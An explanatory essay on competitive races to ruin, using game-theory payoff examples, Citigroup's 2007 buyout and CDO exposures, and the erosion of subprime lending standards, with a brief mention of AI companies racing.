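# Why firms and states keep taking a risk they acknowledge when rivals will not stop

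## What does it mean to keep going because rivals will?

In July 2007 Chuck Prince, chief executive of the American bank Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was describing a pattern that extends well beyond banking. A firm or state sees that its actions may end in disaster, but it continues because it expects its rivals to continue and fears what it would lose by stopping alone. Bankers who lend into a boom, the British and German navies before 1914, and the companies that now build the most capable AI systems may all be examples. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of those companies, said in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote him at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, which presents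 an economic model of such races.

Unilateral restraint means stopping or slowing a risky activity while rivals remain free to continue. A firm or state that gives its rivals as the reason for carrying on is claiming both that restraint would have hurt it and that restraint would have changed nothing. Either claim can be true without the other, and both are easy to make in bad faith.

Some people carry on because they do not see the danger. A lender who thinks that house prices cannot fall is mistaken, and an agreement with his rivals would not help because he would see no reason to sign it. In hindsight, it is hard to tell him from a lender who knew the risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and came from human action and inaction, but this does not show that any particular banker saw it coming.

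Other people see the danger but expect the harm to fall on someone else. Economists call such harm an externality. Richard Michalek, a former senior credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, gave a Senate subcommittee an example in the abbreviation IBGYBG, "I'll be gone, you'll be gone", which he first heard from an impatient investment banker. According to The Nation's report of his testimony, the bankers wanted to collect their one-time fee from each deal and move on to the next. Such a banker would close the deal even if he had no rivals.

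Real actors mix these motives, so the same four questions have to be put to every case:

1. Did the actor recognise the risk at the time? What it wrote or said before the disaster counts for much more than what it remembered afterwards.
2. Would stopping alone have cost it anything, and how much?
3. Did rivals, rather than private gain, drive the choice? The test is what the actor would have done if everyone else had stopped.
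4. Would its stopping have reduced the danger, or would someone else have done the same thing on the same scale?

The hardest thing to establish is usually whether rivals drove the choice, because people give several reasons at once. The economist Thomas Schelling discusses an example from ice hockey in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). After a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the brain, a player told Newsweek that skating without a helmet was foolish and that he did it "because the other guys don't". The magazine also reported other explanations. Bobby Hull blamed vanity, and many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Don Awrey swore after the injury that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he did not.

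A column in the Taipei Times (2005) gives better evidence. Players who skated bareheaded when the choice was theirs almost always voted, in secret ballots, for a rule requiring helmets. A player who merely disliked helmets would have voted no. But the vote doesn't show whether a player would have worn a helmet if he had been sure that all the others would, or would have gone without one to gain the advantage.

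### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a model for each answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, though both would be better off if both stopped. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and fare worse than if both had kept quiet.

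In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and to continue if the other continues. The story here goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can slip away and catch a hare. A hunter who trusts his companions stays at his post. One who doubts them goes after the hare, though he would rather have venison. (Staying at the post corresponds to stopping the risky activity, and chasing the hare to continuing it.)

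The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines both games by the order of four payoffs. Let R be what each side gets if both stop and P what each gets if both continue. Let T be what a side gets by continuing alone, and S what it gets by stopping alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. In a stag hunt, R is higher than both T and P, and S is lower than both. The most important difference is whether T or R is higher, which determines whether a side would still prefer to continue if it knew its rival had stopped.

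A small example shows how a rising danger turns one game into the other. Two firms share a market worth 100. If both stop or both continue, they split it equally. If only one continues, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. If either firm continues, a disaster wipes out everything with probability p, which is the same whether one or both continue. Each firm cares only about its expected payoff, which is its share of the market multiplied by 1 − p if either firm continues.

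| Chance of disaster | Both stop | One continues alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50 each | 80(1 − p) for that firm, 20(1 − p) for its rival | 50(1 − p) each |
| 0.2 | 50 each | 64 and 16 | 40 each |
| 0.5 | 50 each | 40 and 10 | 25 each |

At p = 0.2 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival stops, a firm expects 64 from continuing and 50 from stopping. If its rival continues, it expects 40 from continuing and 16 from stopping. Both therefore continue and expect 40 each, although each would expect 50 if both stopped. Schelling describes the prisoner's dilemma as a case in which a choice affects the other person more than the chooser. That is true here, since a firm that breaks a joint stop gains 14 and its rival loses 34.

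At p = 0.5 the game is a stag hunt. A firm whose rival has stopped gets 50 by stopping too and 40 by continuing, so it now does better to stop. If its rival continues, the firm still does better to continue, because it gets 25 rather than 10.

The switch comes at p = 0.375, where 80(1 − p) = 50 and a firm gains nothing by continuing alone. If its rival continues, the firm in this example does better by continuing too at any p below 1, because 50(1 − p) is larger than 20(1 − p).

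The switch at 0.375 matters because it changes the remedy. Below it, a promise to stop is worthless without a penalty, since each firm would break the promise even if it were certain the other would keep it. Above it, each firm would stop if it could trust the other to stop, so they only need a way to believe each other. That is less demanding than enforcement, though it can still be hard to achieve.

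A firm that prefers to stop if its rival does will still stop only if it is sure enough of its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of its rival stopping at q. Stopping then brings it 50q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q) on average, and continuing brings 80(1 − p)q + 50(1 − p)(1 − q). The two are equal when q = 0.6(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.4, just above the level of risk at which stopping becomes the better response to a rival that stops, the firm must be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will stop. The threshold falls to 60 per cent at p = 0.5 and 15 per cent at p = 0.8. So a firm at p = 0.5 that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats the odds as even, keeps going. Game theorists call continuing "risk-dominant" in this case. Two firms can both see a 50 per cent chance of ruin, both prefer to stop together, and both continue without either making an error of logic.

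The order of moves matters too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a stag hunt is easy to solve if one firm can stop first, in plain view. At p = 0.5, the rival then stops as well, because stopping earns it 50 and continuing earns it 40. At p = 0.2, the rival can continue and take 64, leaving 16 for the firm that stopped. A firm that stops alone can therefore lead its rival to stop or give it an advantage, and may not know beforehand which will happen.

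All of this assumes that the two firms agree about p. If one puts it at 0.5 and the other at 0.2, the optimist will continue whatever the pessimist does. If the pessimist knows this, it expects 10 from stopping and 25 from continuing, so it continues too. Yet each firm, by its own estimate, would have done better if both had stopped. One firm's complacency is enough to keep both going, and the pessimist can truthfully say "we cannot stop alone".

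### What the example leaves out

The payoffs include only the two firms' own gains and losses. If the disaster also ruined depositors or bystanders, their losses could be a hundred times the value of the market and the firms would still switch at 0.375, because neither counts those losses. This is the externality again, and it can be present even in a genuine race. Firms that would stop at 0.375 to protect themselves may stop years too late to protect everyone else.

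In the example, the market also stays at 100 however hard the firms compete, so they gain nothing as a pair by continuing. Suppose instead that it grows to 150 when both continue. At p = 0.2, each firm then expects 60 if both continue and 50 if both stop, so neither wants an agreement to stop. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this Deadlock and, following his fellow political scientist Harrison Wagner, advises analysts to check for it before asking why actors failed to realize a common interest. The same check is useful when a firm says that rivals forced its choice, because a firm in Deadlock may talk about its rivals constantly but would continue even if they stopped.

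The table also assumes that one firm continuing is as dangerous as two. Under that assumption, a lone stop does nothing for safety, which is why stopping alone is never the better choice. If each firm that continues instead has its own independent chance p of setting off the disaster, each expects 50(1 − p)² when both continue, while a firm that stops alone still expects 20(1 − p). Once p passes 0.6, stopping is the better choice even if the rival continues, because it reduces the danger enough to outweigh the smaller payoff. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different game.

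With more than two rivals, whether restraint helps those who practice it may depend on how many others hold back. Schelling imagines whaling crews that keep to a ration. If enough other crews hunt without limit, the ration won't leave the restrained crews better off, however many of them there are, because the whales will disappear anyway. If fewer hunt without limit, the restrained crews can do better than if they had all hunted freely, though the crews that don't join them will do better still.

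Formal models of AI races differ on whether a switch like the one at 0.375 exists. Fudenberg and Koh find one, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a near winner-takes-all race in which the risk of a shared catastrophe deters nobody.

States often compete over safety, and a state may arm without wanting anything that belongs to its rival. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the classic account of this dilemma, in which many of the measures that make one state more secure make others less secure and prompt them to respond in kind. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast or colonies.

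Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does less harm and exploiting others brings less gain. In the two-firm example, if a firm that continued alone took 60 and left 40 for the other, the switch from needing enforcement to needing only trust would come at a danger of about 0.17 instead of 0.375.

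Jervis also found a written example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built one and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the effects would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. W. G. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice, but he did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

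## What did Citigroup's chief executive know when he said the bank was still dancing?

Prince gave the interview in Japan on Monday 9 July 2007. Trouble in American subprime mortgages had already made lenders nervous. Citigroup was one of the biggest lenders to private equity deals, and the Financial Times reported that he denied it was pulling back. Time quoted his full answer, which began with a warning before the words about dancing: "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated." Liquidity here means the ready supply of money from investors willing to buy banks' loans.

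So Prince expected the boom to end, though not soon. Naked Capitalism's *musical chairs theory of markets* (2007), a post on a finance blog, reproduces the article's opening lines, in which he dismisses fears that the music is about to stop. He thought so much money was available that the turmoil in subprime mortgages would not disrupt the boom. He sounds confident there, but in 2010 he said he had had no choice.

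### The loans he was talking about

The quotation has become a motto for the mortgage boom. Prince objected to this when investigators questioned him under threat of prosecution for false statements. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he said he had not been thinking about mortgages. He had been talking about leveraged lending, which means loans to companies that already carry heavy debt, often to finance buyouts.

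Citigroup's chief executive was right that his remark was not about mortgages, though by 2010 he had a strong motive to say so. Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* reproduces a New York Times item of 10 July 2007, headlined "Citi Chief on Buyouts: 'We're Still Dancing'", that ties the remark to private equity loans. The item appeared months before Citigroup's mortgage losses gave anyone a motive to reinterpret the remark.

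In a typical buyout, a private equity firm such as KKR or Carlyle buys a company largely with borrowed money. A bank promises the loan when the parties agree the deal, then tries to sell most of it to investors and keep the fees. If investors stop buying before the bank has sold the loan, it must still lend the money and keep a loan that may already be worth less than the amount lent.

Banks that compete for this business can accept a smaller spread, which is the margin over a benchmark interest rate, or give up covenants, the clauses that let a lender step in when a borrower's finances deteriorate, or both. Bankers call a loan with few covenants "covenant-lite". By Prince's account, the private equity firms had pushed until the terms were very good for them and very poor for the lenders. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes the same loosening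 in corporate loans and commercial property as in housing.

About two weeks after the interview, the big banks gave up trying to sell roughly $20 billion of debt for the buyouts of Chrysler, the American carmaker, and Alliance Boots, the British pharmacy chain, according to Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on the State of LBO Finance* (2007). They kept the loans and hoped that investors would regain confidence. On 2 August, Thal Larsen (2007) reported in *Buy-out deals may be on hold for months* that, by analysts' estimates, large banks had underwritten $300 billion of loans for unfinished deals. The agenda for an October meeting of PwC's Private Equity Club, *Financing and re-financing* (2007), includes a talk called "June 2007…A High Water Mark". If the market did peak in June, Prince said Citigroup was still dancing a week or more after the peak.

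### Asking to be told to stop

On 26 June 2007, thirteen days before the interview, Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hosted a dinner for the heads of the big Wall Street firms and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary. Paulson writes in his memoir that Prince asked that evening whether, given the competitive pressures, regulators shouldn't tamp down some of the riskier practices. He summarizes this as a plea to "order us not to take all these risks". A lawyer for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later read the passage to Prince.

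Prince agreed that he had said something of the kind, though he couldn't confirm the date. He said that competition had ruined the terms on buyout loans and that no bank could back away by itself. Nor could the banks agree to back away together, since his lawyers would have told him he'd go to jail for it. That left the regulators, who could see the problem and had the authority to make everyone tighten up. (They issued guidance on leveraged lending in 2013.)

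Paulson's account is stronger evidence than Prince's confirmation, which adds little because the lawyer read him the story first. Paulson had no obvious reason to do Prince a favour, and elsewhere in the same book he calls Citigroup unwieldy and says it lacked a clear business strategy. But he was writing after the dancing remark had become notorious, and he tells the anecdote as a lead-in to it. In April 2010 a writer at Naked Capitalism asked for evidence that Prince had ever gone to the regulators, and Paulson's memoir provides some, from the man Prince asked.

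Prince's request, like the hockey players' vote for compulsory helmets, suggests that rivals mattered, but it doesn't show whether he would have stopped if the other banks had, or gone after the deals they left behind. It is also weaker evidence than the vote, because a remark over dinner didn't commit him to anything.

A less flattering reading is that Prince wanted relief from competition. He complained that the loans were bad for lenders, and an order to tighten lending terms would have let every bank charge more and demand better protection without risking prosecution for collusion. Businesses in a price war generally want something like that. The request could still have been sincere, because a price war is itself a prisoner's dilemma for the firms in it. But nothing in his account of the dinner suggests that he was worried about what a crash would do to anyone other than the banks.

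### Was it impossible to stop alone?

In the March 2010 interview Prince said that withdrawing alone was impossible "for a number of reasons", but didn't list them. He was more specific at a public hearing in April, after Bill Thomas, a former Republican congressman and the commission's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Naked Capitalism quotes, Thomas said Prince wasn't going to be the one who stopped and said he didn't want to keep walking. Prince answered that Citigroup could have lost market share and key employees, and that he could not tell his bankers the firm wouldn't participate "and expect to have any people left".

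Prince's argument is plausible. People who arrange buyout loans make their living by closing deals, so if their bank stops doing deals, they have a reason to take their skills and contacts to a rival. The cautious bank may then have nobody left to run the business, which could hurt it long after the boom ends. But Prince did not estimate how many people Citigroup would have lost, or give an example of a bank that had lost its people this way.

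He also told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Citigroup's consumer division had for several years stayed out of the most aggressive mortgages that rivals were making, such as loans whose balance grows because the borrower pays less than the interest. The division lost revenue as a result, and he accepted the loss. Holding back may have been easier there than in buyout lending, because a consumer lender depends less on a few employees who could leave. But he could order one part of the bank to pass up profitable business, so when he said "impossible" about buyout loans, he probably meant "very expensive".

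He also had choices short of leaving the business. Citigroup could have taken a smaller share of each loan or refused only the worst terms, though Prince and Thomas both spoke as if a bank had to either take part fully or leave.

He certainly knew that the terms of these loans were poor, but he may not have understood the danger in them as well as the quotation suggests. Bank supervisors concluded at a 2007 meeting that Citigroup's senior managers had not fully appreciated the market risk in the loans waiting for buyers, according to extracts from the minutes published by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A banker can know that each loan is a bad bargain without having worked out what happens when investors refuse all of them in the same week.

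If Citigroup had stopped, the buyout boom would probably have gone on without it. Other banks were at that dinner, and by Prince's account they were fighting for the same deals. The boom broke when the investors stopped buying. But Citigroup could not have been stuck in August with a loan it had turned down in June. Prince could fairly tell anyone who blamed him for the boom that another bank would have made the loans, but that answer would not be much help with a shareholder who asked why Citigroup had to be holding them.

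### The losses came from somewhere else

Prince worried about buyout loans all summer, but collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) ended his career. CDOs are securities built from pooled debts and sold in slices that bear losses in a fixed order, with the "super-senior" slice bearing them last. Citigroup built CDOs out of subprime mortgages and kept many of the super-senior slices. It had also sold "liquidity puts", which were promises to fund other holders of such slices if they could no longer borrow in the market. The risk of a slice could therefore return to Citigroup even after the bank had sold it.

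Citigroup gave the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, a presentation on these holdings in June 2007. It listed super-senior slices worth $14.6 billion but left them out of the total for subprime exposure, because the rating agencies put their chance of default below 0.01 per cent. An internal presentation in September listed another $24.5 billion of liquidity puts. On 1 October Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer, told investors that the bank's subprime exposure had fallen from $24 billion in January to $13 billion at the end of June, and slightly further since. On 4 November the bank announced that its subprime exposure was $55 billion, this time including the super-senior slices and the puts.

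Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he didn't know the bank held any super-senior slices until September, when Tom Maheras, who ran its trading businesses, mentioned them at a weekly meeting. Over the next month Maheras and Randy Barker, the head of fixed income, insisted that the bank would never lose a penny on the slices. Crittenden and David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, urged caution. Prince increasingly sided with them and dismissed Barker in October. Maheras left within days. At about the same time the rating agencies downgraded thousands of mortgage securities, many of them from the top grade to junk.

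Even then, Prince said, he expected losses of a few hundred million dollars at a bank that earned about $5 billion a quarter. On a Saturday in late October, Crittenden called to say the figure was $8 billion. Prince told his wife he would resign if that was true. He spent Monday going through the analysis, concluded that it was right, and submitted his resignation. Some directors argued with him for a couple of days before accepting it. He left on 4 November, the day of the $55 billion announcement.

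### What he would have done with the information

Prince said that even if someone had told him in 2006 about $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it would not have caught his attention. Colleagues had assured him that house prices would have to fall 30 per cent nationwide before Citigroup had real problems, and nothing like that had happened since the Depression. He thought he would have sounded like a lunatic if he had gone to Maheras in the spring of 2007 and ordered him to sell.

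Some of what he wrote at the time supports his account. On 15 August 2007 he warned his directors that conditions in the credit markets were probably worse than what they had read. He discussed leveraged loans first, described the bank's subprime exposure as more limited, and did not mention CDOs. He might have left them out on purpose, but he would be unlikely to have opened with that warning if he had been trying to keep the board calm.

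He did know something about the mortgage market, however. In April 2007 he had said in a speech that lenders were pushing unsuitable loans into poor communities, and that this would come to light when the housing bubble burst. He wrote in his August letter that Citigroup's investment bank underwrote securities made from other lenders' subprime loans. On 30 July a member of his public relations staff had sent him a presentation estimating the industry's losses on mortgage CDOs at $50 billion to $100 billion, though he didn't remember seeing it. By his own account, he never asked which slices of these CDOs Citigroup owned. He called this an excellent question in hindsight, but said it would not have occurred to anyone at the time.

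That last claim goes too far. Prince acknowledged to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that some hedge funds had bet against the housing market. He also said Maheras and Barker later told him that they had tried to hedge the bank's positions when subprime securities began to weaken in March 2007, but had found too few people to trade with. Traders hedge for many reasons, but if the two men considered a loss impossible, it is odd that they tried to protect the bank against one. It is odder still that, after trying, they told Prince in October that there had never been any danger.

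### How far to trust him

Prince had lawyers from two firms beside him and a reputation to rescue, and both of his accounts excuse him. He said that he saw the trouble with the buyout loans but could not act on it, and that he would have acted on the CDOs if he had seen the trouble there. His public apology, which Marketplace (2010) broadcast, covers only the CDOs. He said he was sorry that his management team, like so many others, had not seen the collapse coming. His ignorance of the CDOs is embarrassing for a chief executive to admit, which counts slightly in favour of believing it, but it is also the best defence he could have had against an accusation of misleading investors.

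Prince seems to have remembered the purchase of Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, in a way that favoured him. Near the end of the interview, while listing the risks he had refused, he said that he had "turned down the Ameriquest deal". Earlier that day he had told the same lawyer that he had let his staff buy Ameriquest's lending business, on condition that it stopped making its exotic loans. Citigroup completed the purchase in September 2007. Perhaps he meant that he had turned down the deal as his staff first proposed it, but the later remark on its own gives the impression that Citigroup never bought the business.

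Prince also learned late that Citigroup had been lending to mortgage companies, including Ameriquest. The commission's lawyer added up the credit lines and got more than $11 billion. Prince did not know what kinds of mortgages the lines had financed, and one of the lawyers pointed out that each line had its own restrictions. But one part of the bank may have been financing other companies to make these loans while another part was giving up revenue to avoid them. When the lawyer asked about Richard Bowen, a Citigroup manager who had warned of defective mortgages, Prince said he did not recognize the name.

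Prince also misdated the first mention of the super-senior slices, placing it in the middle of September. Robert Rubin, the former Treasury secretary who sat on Citigroup's board, had written to him about them on 9 September. A colleague had told Rubin that Maheras would not give a clear answer on the subject, and Rubin asked Prince whether that wasn't deeply troubling. Prince replied that he hadn't seen Maheras avoid any questions. The dating error is understandable, since Prince was recalling a hectic month two and a half years later. The exchange matters more because it shows a director pressing harder than Prince did.

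### Did rivals make Citigroup keep the CDOs?

Competition may explain why Citigroup made so many CDOs. It ranked first or second in the business, and the volume of its deals grew by 50 per cent from 2005 to 2006. But rivals gave it no reason to keep the super-senior slices. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the difference between Citigroup and other banks was that "Our guys didn't sell the super seniors". He did not know whether his traders had tried to sell the slices and failed, or had kept them because they seemed so safe. According to an internal review in September 2007, the bank had relied on its ability to find buyers instead of hedging, which fits either explanation.

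The other possible explanation is private gain. In April 2008 the Federal Reserve told Citigroup's board that senior managers had put revenue growth ahead of proper risk management. Prince accepted that pay might have tempted someone running a trading desk to be too aggressive, but denied that it had influenced him. He said he had kept almost every share he received from the company, while the price fell from more than $50 to 97 cents. That makes him a poor example of a banker who expects to leave before the losses arrive, but his shareholding doesn't show whether pay influenced the traders who put the slices on the bank's books.

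Selling the slices early would have cost Citigroup the income on them and perhaps a discount to attract buyers. The bank could still have stayed in the CDO business, so Prince's whole defence of the buyout loans, the fear of losing clients and staff, hardly applies. If Maheras and Barker were right about the market, it was too late to get out cheaply by the spring of 2007. If Citigroup had sold earlier, without the liquidity puts, the buyers would have borne most of its loss. To reduce the danger to everyone else, the bank would have had to make fewer CDOs.

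## Did competition wear down mortgage lending standards, and what became of lenders that held back?

Prince's own statement is the main evidence for his complaint that competition had ruined the terms on buyout loans. There are enough records to test the same complaint for American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak or short credit histories). *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) reports that new subprime lending almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, to $600 billion, and grew from 9 to 20 per cent of all new mortgages.

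Competition first hurts a careful lender by reducing the number of loans it makes. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month, sells them at a profit of $2,000 each, and spends $1.5 million a month on offices and staff, which leaves it $500,000. Then a rival stops asking borrowers to prove their income and takes 300 of its customers. Some of them can't prove what they earn, and others want to avoid the paperwork. The careful lender now loses $100,000 a month, even if the 700 borrowers who stay are all sound. It can shrink, or it can drop the requirement too and win its customers back. If it drops the requirement, both lenders have as many customers as they started with, but neither has proof of what its borrowers earn.

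Matching rivals was more tempting because lenders increasingly passed their loans on through securitisation, which means pooling loans and selling bonds backed by them. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, told the official crisis inquiry that lenders had securitised fewer than half of subprime mortgages in 2000 but virtually all new ones by early 2007 (FCIC, *Commission Hearing*, 2010). A lender could still lose money if a borrower defaulted so soon that investors made it buy the loan back, but otherwise the loss fell on someone else.

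Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also describe a less obvious pressure, drawn from earlier theoretical work. A lender can't easily tell whether another lender has already rejected an unfamiliar applicant. In quiet times many of these applicants have been rejected elsewhere, so lenders have good reason to check them carefully. In a boom most are new to the market, and a lender can make money by approving nearly everyone. Each lender may be acting sensibly, yet the banking system ends up with worse loans and a greater chance of a crisis. This could happen even if no lender responded to a rival's looser terms.

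### Did lenders loosen when newcomers arrived?

The economists had records of more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006, covering 387 metropolitan areas. They measured lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down. To test the effect of competition, they examined whether lenders already active in an area at the start of a year denied fewer applications when newcomers won a larger share of the market. They compared each area with itself over time, removed nationwide changes, and controlled for local house prices, incomes, unemployment, growth in applications and other factors.

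For every 10 percentage points of the market that newcomers took, the share of applications that incumbent subprime lenders denied fell by about 1.5 points. A rise of one standard deviation in the newcomers' market share, about 12 points, would therefore lower the denial rate by 1.8 points, from its average of 51 per cent to about 49 per cent. Among prime lenders, which serve borrowers with better credit, the estimated effect was about a sixth as large and statistically weak.

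The same study allows a rough comparison with other influences on subprime lending. Each figure below is the estimated fall in the denial rate when that influence rises by one standard deviation.

| Influence | Fall in subprime denial rate |
|---|---|
| Number of applications | 4 points |
| Number of competing lenders | 3 points |
| House price growth | 2 points |
| Newcomers' market share (incumbent lenders only) | 1.8 points |
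| Share of loans sold within a year, 2000–2003 | 1.2 points |
| Share of loans sold within a year, 2004–2006 | 2.3 points |

The table includes two measures of competition, the number of lenders and the newcomers' share, and neither is negligible. But the large number of applicants, rising house prices and investors' readiness to buy the loans also help explain the decline in lending standards.

Dell’Ariccia and colleagues take the result as evidence that newcomers "forced" incumbent lenders to cut their standards. They add that the newcomers could borrow more cheaply, at an average of 2.7 per cent against 2.9 per cent for incumbents. They also checked whether high denial rates had attracted the newcomers, and found almost no connection. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Both groups may have been responding to the same local optimism. Newcomers may also have drawn away the riskiest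 applicants, which would lower the incumbents' denial rate even if they applied the same rules as before. The records contain no credit scores, so it is hard to be sure.

The paper's emphasis changed when it was published in a journal. The abstract of the published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), attributes the looser lending to rising demand for loans and does not mention newcomers. The omission isn't a retraction, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the entry result.

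The lenders' excuse has another problem. In the two-lender example, dropping the paperwork only moves customers back and forth, but in the actual market it also brought in people who could not have borrowed before, so lenders as a group did more business. A lender that expected to profit from this growth, and to sell the loans before they went bad, would not have wanted an agreement to tighten standards, however fierce the competition was. Oye calls this situation Deadlock.

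### What lenders did with the warnings

On 1 September 2004, well before the crash, Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, wrote to his executives that there was "a clear deterioration in the credit quality of loans being originated", at other lenders as well as his own. The letter, quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*, is good evidence that he recognised the problem at the time. But he doesn't say in the quoted passage that Countrywide had to copy its rivals.

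New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender in America, is a less sympathetic example. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, its quality assurance staff audited a sample of loans and reported severe errors, including signs of predatory lending. Brad Morrice, the chief operating officer and later chief executive, recommended removing the staff's results from the statistical tools that tracked how loans performed. The company later dissolved the quality assurance department and dismissed its staff. New Century's internal auditors rated the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews, and the president of the lending subsidiary cut the auditors' budget, complaining that they were trying to dictate business practices.

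Competition could explain why New Century made loans it knew were poor, but it can't easily explain why the company stopped measuring their quality, because a lender can match a rival's terms and still keep its auditors. The examiner in New Century's bankruptcy blamed a "brazen obsession with increasing loan originations".

### Rules that reached only some lenders

A regulator that tightens the rules for its own banks faces much the same problem as a bank that tightens alone, because borrowers can go to a lender the rules don't cover. Greenspan, defending his own record, told the FCIC that federal supervision was an important reason banks and their affiliates made fewer of the most controversial loans than independent mortgage companies did. But federal bank regulators did not supervise the independent companies, which could go on making those loans.

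Fraud reporting had a similar gap. Federally insured banks and their affiliates had to report suspected fraud to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, but Ameriquest and New Century did not have to. Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the FBI, asked Congress without success to make every lender report what it knew about fraud. Even that requirement might not have been enough. Wells Fargo did have to report, but Darcy Parmer, a former fraud analyst there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that she knew of hundreds of fraud cases in its home equity division that the bank never reported. She said the bank went ahead with at least half of the loans she flagged.

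Uneven regulation of lenders did not fully excuse the Federal Reserve, because the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act let it write rules for lenders of every kind. By Greenspan's account, it used the act to extend protection to more loans and restrict particular abuses, such as "flipping" borrowers from one loan to another. It could also raise interest rates, and did so from the middle of 2004. Prime lenders then began to deny more applications, but Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found no such increase among subprime lenders in 2005. They suggest that low introductory rates on subprime loans may have hidden the higher cost of borrowing.

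Many officials also did not think the danger was great. During the boom, the committee that sets American interest rates heard five presentations on housing and mortgages, one of which concluded that the national mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break". Richard Brown, chief economist of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, was more worried, writing that credit appeared to have caused the boom, which could end in a bust across the whole system. A regulator who agreed with the presentation would have had little reason to act, even with authority over every lender.

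### What it cost to hold back

As standards fell, the investment firm PIMCO, whose CDO unit had been one of the largest in the country, announced that it would manage no new CDOs. A CDO manager chooses the debts that go into the security and earns fees for looking after them. *The Madness*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, gives managing director Scott Simon's reasons. He thought the quality of mortgage securities was getting worse and that the rating agencies were too lenient with new kinds of loan that had almost no track record. He told an industry conference that PIMCO would not "hurt accounts or damage our reputation for fees".

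Armand Pastine, chief operating officer of the rival Maxim Group, replied at the same conference that pulling out of a viable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later failed to pay interest, even on bonds that had started with the top rating, and the other six were downgraded to junk.

Those results support PIMCO's judgement of the market, though they don't show that Maxim lost by staying. The investors bore the losses while the managers collected fees, and by then managers were putting less of their own money into their deals than earlier in the decade.

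PIMCO gave up its fees on new deals for as long as the boom lasted. Those fees were becoming less valuable anyway, and Wing Chau, another manager, said that fees on CDOs made from riskier mortgage securities had fallen by half over time. Managers could make up the difference by running more deals, so competition also led to more CDOs in this way. PIMCO was also one of the largest investment firms in the country, with other clients who might leave if it put its name to bad securities. A firm that managed only CDOs would have had to give up its whole business to do the same. PIMCO's withdrawal didn't stop the boom, since new managers were still entering the market.

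Refusing a single deal was cheaper. Ira Wagner, who ran the CDO group at the investment bank Bear Stearns, told the FCIC that he turned away Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that wanted to help choose the assets in a CDO and bet against it, because he thought this would encourage the fund to pick the worst ones. Goldman Sachs arranged a CDO with Paulson's help and later paid a record fine because its marketing materials had not disclosed the fund's role. Wagner's refusal kept Bear Stearns out of that case, but it didn't protect the investors who bought from Goldman or prevent Bear Stearns from collapsing in March 2008.

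The insurer AIG held back too late. It had been selling protection against losses on the super-senior slices of CDOs, and began to wind this down as house prices peaked in 2006. That might have ended the CDO boom, but the securities firms began to keep more of the risk themselves. Gary Gorton, the finance professor who had designed AIG's model for these deals, found this odd, given what he and his colleagues had concluded. AIG was still liable for the protection it had already sold, and the American government had to rescue it in September 2008. Similarly, the lender in the earlier example can stop making bad loans this month and still fail because of last year's loans, if it has kept them.

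A careful lender loses less business when its competitors are careful too. Canada shows what may happen when lenders across a country are more careful. House prices there rose strongly, then fell only modestly and briefly. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, credited tighter lending standards than in the United States, along with differences in regulation and in the structure of the financial system. With so many differences between the two countries, it is hard to say how much the standards themselves contributed.

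### What insiders did with their own money

The main alternative to the competition explanation is that people in the business believed the boom would last. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the homes people in the business bought and sold for themselves. A trader may sell bad securities at work because his bonus depends on it, but he has good reason to be careful with his own house. If he knew a crash was coming, he should have sold property, or at least not bought more.

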